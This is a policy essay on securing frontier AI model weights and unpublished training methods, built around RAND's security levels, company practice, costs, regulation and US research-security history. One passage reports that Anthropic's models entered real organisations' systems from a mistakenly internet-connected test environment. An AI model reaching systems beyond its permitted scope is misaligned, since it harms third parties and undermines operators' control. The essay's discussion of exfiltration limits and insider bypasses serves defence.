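In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's 2024 study to cover algorithmic secrets. They kept its five classes of attacker and drew up a parallel scale of protection, ISL1 to ISL5. They list 44 ways attackers could obtain these secrets, including new ones such as getting a researcher to reveal a secret in conversation, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees.

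The 20 experts consulted considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these routes depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing up secrets so that each person knows only some of them:

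- At ISL2, researchers informally share sensitive work only with the team that needs it.
- At ISL3, the organisation keeps a list of who may see each project and monitors what passes between projects.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the projects, so even a spy who gets hired should reach only one.
- At ISL5, nobody may work on more than one of the most secret projects, and nobody may do such work from home.

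An organisation also needs suitable protection for its weights, but it can choose different levels for weights and methods. For example, it might combine SL4 for weights with ISL2 for methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The paper adds detail about the top level, including separate suppliers for each project, travel restrictions and living quarters on site, but says organisations may need government help to reach it.

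### What the main controls stop

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another place to break in, and they can try to bribe, deceive or impersonate anyone with access. RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on what they can take out. It would let up to 50 people work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

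A company can reduce the conflict by letting most staff use the model without access to its weights. Researchers who study the model's inner workings need more access, and many of their popular tools are built for full access to the weights, so the company would have to replace or restrict those tools.

#### Two-person approval

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the complete weights. These rules stop a single dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over one account. They fail if the system has an emergency override that one person can use. An intruder who controls two accounts can also propose a change with one and approve it with the other, so SL4 adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours, during which someone else may notice the change.

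#### Limits on outgoing data

If an intruder can send out only one megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days, compared with four and a half hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection. Compressing the file first would shorten the theft. The limit gives defenders more time to notice and stop the theft, but the intruders at the Australian National University and in Microsoft's email went unnoticed for longer than 23 days.

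RAND's example for SL4 is much stricter, allowing all connections together to send out no more than 5% of the size of the weights in a year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second, so sending out a complete copy would take 20 years. The hardware has to enforce the limit, for example with a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder may gain control of the software.

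It is hard to run a popular chatbot under such a limit. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, the model can send about 500 words of plain English a second, enough for 25 customers who each receive 20 words a second. The company could run many isolated servers, each with its own limit, but an intruder who got into 100 of them could collect a full copy in about ten weeks. This may be why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

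The total amount of data that can leave matters more than the limit for each person. At SL3, one of RAND's examples would keep the output of researchers' own code below 1% of the size of the weights each year, or 20 gigabytes for this model. Another would allow each researcher one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts, which could add up to 600 gigabytes a year.

No such limit protects an algorithmic secret that fits in a single message.

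#### Isolated clusters

An isolated cluster is a group of computers cut off from the internet and from the company's ordinary network. An intruder who gets in through an employee's email cannot reach the weights, and anyone who does reach them has no easy way to send them out. At SL5, several people must review anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Even if the reviewers missed everything, removing two terabytes would take 40 months.

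Isolation suits training and some research better than a public service, which has to receive customers' questions and send back answers. The experts saw *confidential computing* as the most important next step here. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even the person who runs the machine cannot read them. In 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on graphics processors, and the available versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

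#### Vetted suppliers

At SL3, any supplier whose staff, software or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company. This prevents attackers from choosing the weakest supplier, as they may have done with Mercor. The rule is hard to apply to free software. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass the strict review it recommends at SL4, because each package depends on so many others.

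Mathur says Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This means the company has to trust fewer outside developers. But its own programs may contain new flaws, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them.

#### Insider programmes

An insider programme combines background checks, monitoring and an easy way for staff to report concerns. RAND recommends screening people with access to weights every six months. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. For example, the colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China knew of behaviour worth reporting.

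In the other 60% of cases, apparently nobody noticed anything. An insider programme therefore works best together with the technical controls, which also restrict employees who give no cause for suspicion.

### A university group with unpublished methods

Imagine a group of 15 researchers who have found a cheaper way to train models and plan to publish it in six months. They need to protect the method, which is in their code, drafts, chat messages and memories. If they also plan to release the trained model, there is no point in guarding the model file afterward.

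The most likely attackers are phishers who write to the whole department, hackers who exploit an outdated university server, and former members of the group. The first two are SL2-class threats even if the hackers work for a state. A state is unlikely to spend a year and $10 million on a method it could read about in six months. A reasonable target is therefore ISL2 for the method and SL2 for the computers, with a few ISL3 measures for this project.

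In practice, the group should:

- keep the work within the team and off personal email accounts;
- encrypt every laptop and require physical security keys or passkeys;
- close accounts on the day somebody leaves;
- keep a list of who may see the method, and store it separately from other projects (an ISL3 measure);
- ban personal devices for this work (also ISL3);
- agree before each conference what members may say about it.

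The group would still be exposed to a dishonest member or to a state that singled it out. It also depends on university administrators and shared servers that it does not control. If the university's central systems fall short of SL2, the group cannot reach SL2 by itself, but it can move the project to a better-run service. It can also publish sooner, which ends the risk of theft but makes the paper less polished.

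The answer would be different for a method that has military uses or would stay secret for years. A state might then consider a larger operation worthwhile, and a group that cannot reach at least ISL3 should think about whether to hold the material at all.

### A company with a leading model

RAND distinguishes five places where a company may have to protect its model's weights: training, research, internal use, the service it offers the public, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected of these places.

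Criminals, rivals, dishonest employees and several governments would all like to have the file. Its value to an intelligence agency may also have grown. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that US officials disclosed in late 2026 that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. An agency that collects other countries' encrypted messages has reason to want a model that can do this.

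The company needs SL4 against standard state operations and SL5 if it expects to be a leading state's top priority. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on anything that takes years. The company should therefore finish SL3 while it designs isolated data centres and recruits specialists for SL4. At SL3, its security team needs at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, including one with direct experience of state hackers. At SL4, it needs about 100 people, at least ten of them with such experience.

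In 2024 RAND named seven measures that leading companies could complete within a year. Companies were to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access, restrict how those people can use the weights, hire outsiders to test the system by attacking it, add independent layers of defence, set up a programme against insider threats and adopt confidential computing. A company that still lacks one of these measures in late 2026 has less excuse than one that lacks a device which SL5 requires but nobody sells.

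Even after all this, a leading state might succeed. The company can reduce the damage by keeping its most dangerous model in fewer data centres, or by not training a more capable one until its protection has improved.

### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

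The companies' exact level is uncertain. According to Daily Sabah, the rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Press accounts do not identify who made the assessments, when, or which of the companies' systems they covered. RAND wrote the scale but did not necessarily rate the companies.

Better evidence supports the broader conclusion that neither company can reliably keep out a leading state. Rosen said so under her own name, and Anthropic had conceded as much in its August risk report.

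SL3 is the level at which a system should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company slightly below it may not reliably stop even these attackers. Gupta and the Free Press Journal may therefore be too optimistic in taking the rating to mean that the companies can deter criminals.

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports both companies' replies. Anthropic said that countering advanced state hackers requires more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that protecting its models is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither offered a rating of its own. The reported ratings cover only these two companies, so they don't show whether Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers are better or worse protected.

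#### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April, after the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company says it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and says most teams had met their targets by early summer.

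These are the right kinds of measures, but the company did not publish how many accounts remain or how many exceptions it allows to the block on traffic. It also acknowledged that its effort had missed model evaluations, especially those that outside firms run. In July it disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems from a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they show why independent layers of defence matter, because the company had relied largely on one layer, the correct configuration of the test environment.

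Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to security and other safety work. It has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

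In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Six weeks is a significant delay for a company whose American rivals are often only a few months behind or ahead, so it is better evidence of commitment than a statement. It does not show what level of protection the company has reached. The Financial Times published the rating after the announcement, but the assessments may predate the new clusters.

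Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. This number is hard to interpret, because it covers flaws of unknown severity and grows with the effort spent looking for them. It would be more useful to know how many serious flaws are still open and how long they have been open.

RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors so that none can pressure the company into weakening its security. This became harder for Anthropic when it went public on 19 November, because it can no longer choose most of its shareholders. It could still vet its directors and largest investors.

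### How a promise of protection can go wrong

A dispute about Anthropic's cloud providers shows that a security promise can seem precise while its main point remains unclear. Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. In a policy updated in May 2025, it promised strong protection of its model weights against listed attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

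In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise:

1. To serve customers from a provider's data centre, Anthropic has to put the weights on machines there.
2. A senior executive at the provider could give the provider's own spies physical access to those machines and have the records altered.
3. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could probably extract the weights.
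4. Anthropic is therefore not protected against corporate spies at three of the world's largest companies.

An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders. This is true only if a Google executive or an Amazon technician counts as an insider at Anthropic. The critic asked a number of other people and found that nobody outside the company read the policy this way. The critic estimated that this broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100.

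The employee then explained that the term referred to people with *authorised* access to the weights, and that the providers did not have thousands of them. But this narrower reading weakens the original defence. If most of the providers' staff are not insiders, the promise covers them, and Anthropic has to show that they cannot get the weights.

| Who counts as an insider | Does the promise cover spies on a cloud provider's staff? |
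|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Yes |
| Anybody with access to machines that process the weights | No, if they can reach those machines |
| Anybody with authorised access to the weights | Yes, except for the few whom Anthropic has authorised |

The two sides also disagreed about whether such people could take the weights. A defender of the providers pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gap in that design. The critic replied that somebody who can tamper with the hardware has other ways to get access. Anthropic's deputy head of security said the company applied the same standard in the cloud as elsewhere, but could not discuss particular partners. Nobody has produced evidence that a provider stole or tried to steal the weights, and the critic estimated only about a 6% chance that a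 provider would consider it worth trying within a year.

RAND's framework largely avoids the argument about who is an insider. At SL3, a supplier with access to sensitive material must be as secure as the company, whether or not its staff count as insiders. The weights must also be on machines that the cloud provider does not share with other customers. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service is not enough for SL4. A checker who uses the framework can therefore go straight to asking what would stop a technician who opens the machine.

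### What an outside checker should ask for

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal systems, as ProtoThema reports. Access is useful only if the evaluators know what to look for. A checker who has to judge a claim such as "we meet SL3" should ask for:

1. A list of every place where the weights exist, including backups, cloud data centres and partners' machines. The checker should search the network for copies that are missing from the list.
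2. The attackers the company claims to stop, described by their people, time and money, and the attackers it excludes.
3. The number of people who can use, read or copy the weights, counting suppliers' staff, and the number who needed that access in the past month.
4. The records of the last few times somebody copied the weights, with the names of those who approved it, and a demonstration that one administrator cannot bypass the approval.
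5. The total amount of data that can leave each protected system in a day. The checker should test the limit by trying to send out a harmless file as large as the weights.
6. The full results of attacks by hired outsiders. RAND recommends giving such a team ample money, the system's design and code, and an employee's login details. The checker should also ask what the company did not let the team try.
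7. Proof that each important supplier meets the same level, and an account of what its staff could do with physical access to the machines.
8. The time the security team took to notice the last simulated theft, compared with the time a thief would need to remove the file.
9. The number of serious flaws that are still open, and the age of the oldest.
10. All exceptions to the rules since the last check, and who allowed them.

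A company may refuse to publish the answers because a list of its weaknesses would help attackers. It can still publish its level of protection, the systems and attackers the check covered, the date of the check, and who carried it out. The date matters because a new model, supplier or data centre can make an old rating wrong.

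## What stronger protection costs and who should provide it

A leading AI company can afford to keep out criminals. Keeping out the most capable states would take years and a great deal of money, and would slow the company's research. No company has much reason to pay for that by itself. Universities face a different problem, because past efforts to protect research from China mostly burdened researchers of Chinese origin.

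### The price of keeping out a state

When Anthropic (2026) revised its voluntary safety policy in February, it reported that it had introduced the safeguards its current models needed "at reasonable costs". It did not expect this to hold for more capable models, and thought some measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies can use private money to reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require the active support of national security agencies.

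The only published figure for the whole effort is Nevo's very rough estimate, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions" of dollars. This presumably includes the buildings and chips, many of which a company would have to buy anyway, so the extra cost of security could be far lower.

#### Slower research

The most detailed description of working at SL5 is a first draft from a task force that includes security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires all development to take place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights sit in even more isolated "enclaves", each inside a single facility. Researchers may run code in an enclave only after somebody has tested and signed it. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted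 disks.

That last rule could prevent a company from training one model across several data centres. The draft speculates that couriers could instead carry updates between sites once a day. It lists the problem as an open question, along with whether encryption could make a long-distance connection safe enough.

Anthropic's delay to its next model is the best-documented sacrifice a company has made for stronger protection. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January. Security is only part of the reason for the delay, which is also meant to improve the model's alignment.

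#### Lost customers

A company that serves the public needs copies of its model in many data centres that exchange data with the internet all day. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, using hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build them today with proven technology, though in 2024 it wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

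These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people with physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a popular chatbot, but a company could keep its most dangerous model in such a facility and sell a weaker one to everyone else.

Losing customers may also matter less in future. Thiergart and colleagues expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company. But the company would still need income to pay for its chips.

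#### Fewer and more closely watched people

The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers. For the top two, investigators interview employees and their references. Staff with access to the most sensitive material are also monitored intensively and face restrictions after they leave. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and they have to work in pairs.

Gekker and colleagues recommend deeper background checks, but warn that excessive ones can slow research, make a company depend on too few people and put off talented applicants. This last effect is hard to measure, because people who never apply do not appear in a company's records.

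### Why companies stop short

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. Most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily while its competitors don't.

An invented example shows how the first reason works. Suppose that a theft would cost a company $3 billion and everyone else $30 billion, and that a $1 billion security programme would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The expected benefit to the company is:

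0.1 × $3 billion = $0.3 billion

The benefit to everyone, including the company, is:

0.1 × $33 billion = $3.3 billion

The programme is worth more than three times what it costs, but a company that considers only its own losses will reject it.

Competition adds to the problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The company benefits from this conclusion, so the argument deserves some suspicion. But the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which criticises the companies' security claims, also concludes that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 on its own.

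GovAI describes another problem with promises a company makes to itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to find that.

### Who should act

#### Governments should require protection and help to build it

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants the US government more involved because it has classified threat assessments and specialists that the companies lack. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal.

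In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which need approval before they may fly. He proposes that the law require strong security for model weights, regular testing by hired attackers, and cooperation with the government against major threats. In November 2026, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would let regulators block the training or use of a model whose capabilities have grown faster than its protection, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

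The best argument for a legal requirement is that it applies to every company, so none falls behind a competitor by complying. It would not bind companies in China, which is partly why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports. Both policies could help Anthropic commercially, since it can afford to comply with rules that a smaller rival might not be able to afford.

Supporters of this position can answer those who consider theft inevitable that protection does not have to be perfect. A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 is still exposed to a state's top-priority operations, but each leading state can run only a handful of those a year.

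#### No company can get there soon, so plan for theft

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that companies on the current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The task force hopes to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, but this is a target rather than a forecast. A company may therefore create its most valuable model before it can protect that model.

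If that is right, a government should not base its strategy on keeping a rival from getting the best models. Before a company trains a model, it should ask whether it could accept a hostile state having it. The rest of society should prepare for attackers with the most capable AI, for example by fixing old software and securing the networks of hospitals and utilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry neglect this kind of long-term resilience while devoting extensive resources to restricting access.

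People who hold this view can reply to Amodei that a legal duty to stop every state would require something nobody can yet do. Companies would have to halt development or persuade regulators to weaken the definition. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels in its own policy so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. A regulator under pressure from a whole industry might find it harder to refuse a weaker definition.

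Planning for theft could become an excuse for not trying to prevent it. It also treats all models alike, although RAND's design suggests that a company could already protect a finished model that only a few hundred people need to use. Planning for theft and trying to prevent it are compatible if the law requires the protection that is achievable now and governments prepare in case it fails.

#### Keep research and models open

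Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models in July 2026. Several of the signatories keep their own best weights secret, so signing the letter does not mean that a company opposes security. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run them need chips.

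Researchers have a different reason. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, argues that scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. He says losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Secrecy can also hide dangers, because if each employee knows about only one project, fewer people can notice that a model is unsafe or that a company's public claims are false. The Stimson Center adds that restricting access concentrates power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. Amodei partly shares this worry and writes that neither companies nor governments can safely be given full control of AI.

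His remedies are regulation and stronger checks within companies, such as the independent trust that is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. In November he also proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. This would let outsiders check a secret model, but each evaluator is also another person whom a spy could bribe or impersonate. If 50 people work directly with the weights, adding five evaluators raises that number by 10%. The added risk seems acceptable in return for an outside check, provided the evaluators go through the same vetting as employees.

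Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's July post, he gives the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a defence would take years to roll out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the security argument sound but notes that a rich laboratory can more easily afford such rules than a small open-source team.

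The case for openness is strong for most university research, since the researchers intend to publish it anyway. It is weakest for a model that can find flaws in important software faster than people can repair them.

### What only a government can offer

A company can buy guards, locks and good engineers. It cannot buy these:

- **Classified warnings.** An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service has chosen a particular company or employee as a target. The company can act on this only if some of its staff are cleared to hear it.
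- **Deeper vetting.** American security clearances cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use and sometimes a polygraph test, and lying can be a crime. An ordinary employer usually checks only criminal records and past jobs. Nevo points to nuclear power, where the regulator already has special rules on screening staff.
- **Testing by state hackers.** Nevo proposes attacks every three months by the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA, using zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' login details.
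- **Deterrence.** The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority of all. A company cannot impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

Each has drawbacks. A company with customers in Europe or Asia may not want them to know that the NSA has been inside its systems. The agency may also hesitate to use its best zero-days in a test, because the company would want the flaws fixed. Long partnerships can outlast the government that started them. Gekker and colleagues cite successful partnerships with contracts of over 20 years, while an American president serves four or eight years.

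Others want the government to pay part of the cost. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a security standard for models that companies use only internally, with American technical and financial support. The standard would require, at a minimum, protection against the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

#### CISA after the cuts

Outside the intelligence services, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the natural agency to do much of this work. Nevo's plan would have it help audit AI companies' software, design staff screening and advise on access to model weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest building on CISA's existing arrangements for exchanging warnings with companies.

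CISA had more than 3,000 employees at the beginning of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year through dismissals, resignations and early retirement. It still issues warnings and responds to incidents, including the attacks with Artex, but it has fewer people for its existing work, let alone for helping AI companies or universities. A government that wants to require more security from companies would have to rebuild this capacity or give the work to another agency, such as the NSA, which has more expertise but also conducts espionage itself.

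### What the law requires of AI companies

The main rules in the United States and the European Union require AI companies to choose a level of protection, describe it and report certain failures. No law in either place requires them to reach a particular RAND level.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks on security | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, and follow their own plan | 15 days for critical safety incidents; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
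| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Companies name the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
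| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; minimum standards for controls to follow | None reported |

Under the reporting rule in California's SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights or their theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copies a model for later use will probably not trigger that part of the law. The European code asks companies to report such a theft whether or not it has hurt anyone, but only its signatories have promised to follow it, and Meta refused to sign.

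California and the European code both stop requiring a company to protect a model's weights once the company releases them publicly. This makes sense, because anyone can then download them. But a company can also avoid the requirement by publishing a dangerous model, although it still has other safety obligations.

The White House accord may become more demanding. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company abandoning a voluntary promise can endanger the public.

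A proposed federal law known as Frontier would apply rules like California's and New York's across the country and permanently override the states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that only one official in the Commerce Department could enforce the rules, so they would go unenforced if that official were not interested.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors soon also charged academics, mostly with hiding from American universities and funding agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding. Hiding such ties can be fraud, but it is not evidence that anyone stole research.

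In 2021, MIT Technology Review collected 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The low share of convictions is partly due to defendants who lived in China and never came to court, so the cases of academics in the United States are a better test:

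- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.
- Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest.
- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in April 2022. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions, and an appeals court overturned the last remaining one in 2024.
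- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was convicted in December 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

Prosecutors had more success against actual spies. In November 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and he later received 20 years in prison.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that he had found no racial bias in its decisions but that it had created a harmful perception of bias. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to revive it under another name, but the bill did not become law.

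#### What it did to researchers

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. An association that campaigns for these scholars ran the survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true percentages could be lower.

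A 2024 Stanford research brief found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain part of the increase.

For AI, this could defeat the purpose of the prosecutions. China can learn far more from an experienced researcher who moves there legally than from most stolen documents. Many of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, so vetting that treats a Chinese background as a warning sign would affect a large part of the field. Checks on specific conduct, such as a hidden second job or unexplained copying, would have caught Linwei Ding without putting his colleagues under suspicion.

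### Research-security rules since then

Later rules rely more on disclosure and training than on prosecution. They differ in how binding they are.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | Conditions on federal research money | Guidance, with binding laws on visas, exports and deals | A 2024 recommendation to member states, with binding export rules |
| People | Researchers disclose foreign posts and funding; members of "malign" foreign talent programmes cannot receive grants | Many foreign researchers need security clearance for a visa to work on sensitive subjects, including AI | Institutions assess risks without discriminating by nationality |
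| Partners and deals | Export licences for some technology | Government can block deals, including licences of university technology | Institutions check partners; AI is among the technologies considered most sensitive |
| Cyber security | A programme at institutions with over $50 million a year in federal research funding | Guidance and funders' conditions | EU law covers research organisations; each country decides whether to include universities |

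AI departments in the United States have the most paperwork. Staff who apply for federal grants must list their foreign appointments and funding and complete security training. Under White House guidelines from July 2024, large institutions also need rules for foreign travel. Work that researchers intend to publish openly is generally exempt from export controls, but a confidential project with a company may not be. If it isn't exempt, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory can count as an export.

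British departments can ask a government team for advice before they agree to a partnership. The government can also intervene directly. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, the first deal it blocked under a new investment law.

The European recommendation leaves most decisions to universities and national governments. It applies the same approach to every country instead of naming China, which reduces the risk of discrimination but gives a department less help in deciding which partnerships deserve attention.

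Most of these rules cover people and partnerships, but the hackers in the known university cases didn't need either. UNC6508 entered through a survey server, and the attackers at the Australian National University used an email. A department could therefore follow every disclosure and travel rule and still be easy to break into. If it can afford only one improvement, physical security keys for all staff will do more against those hackers than an additional disclosure form on foreign contacts.
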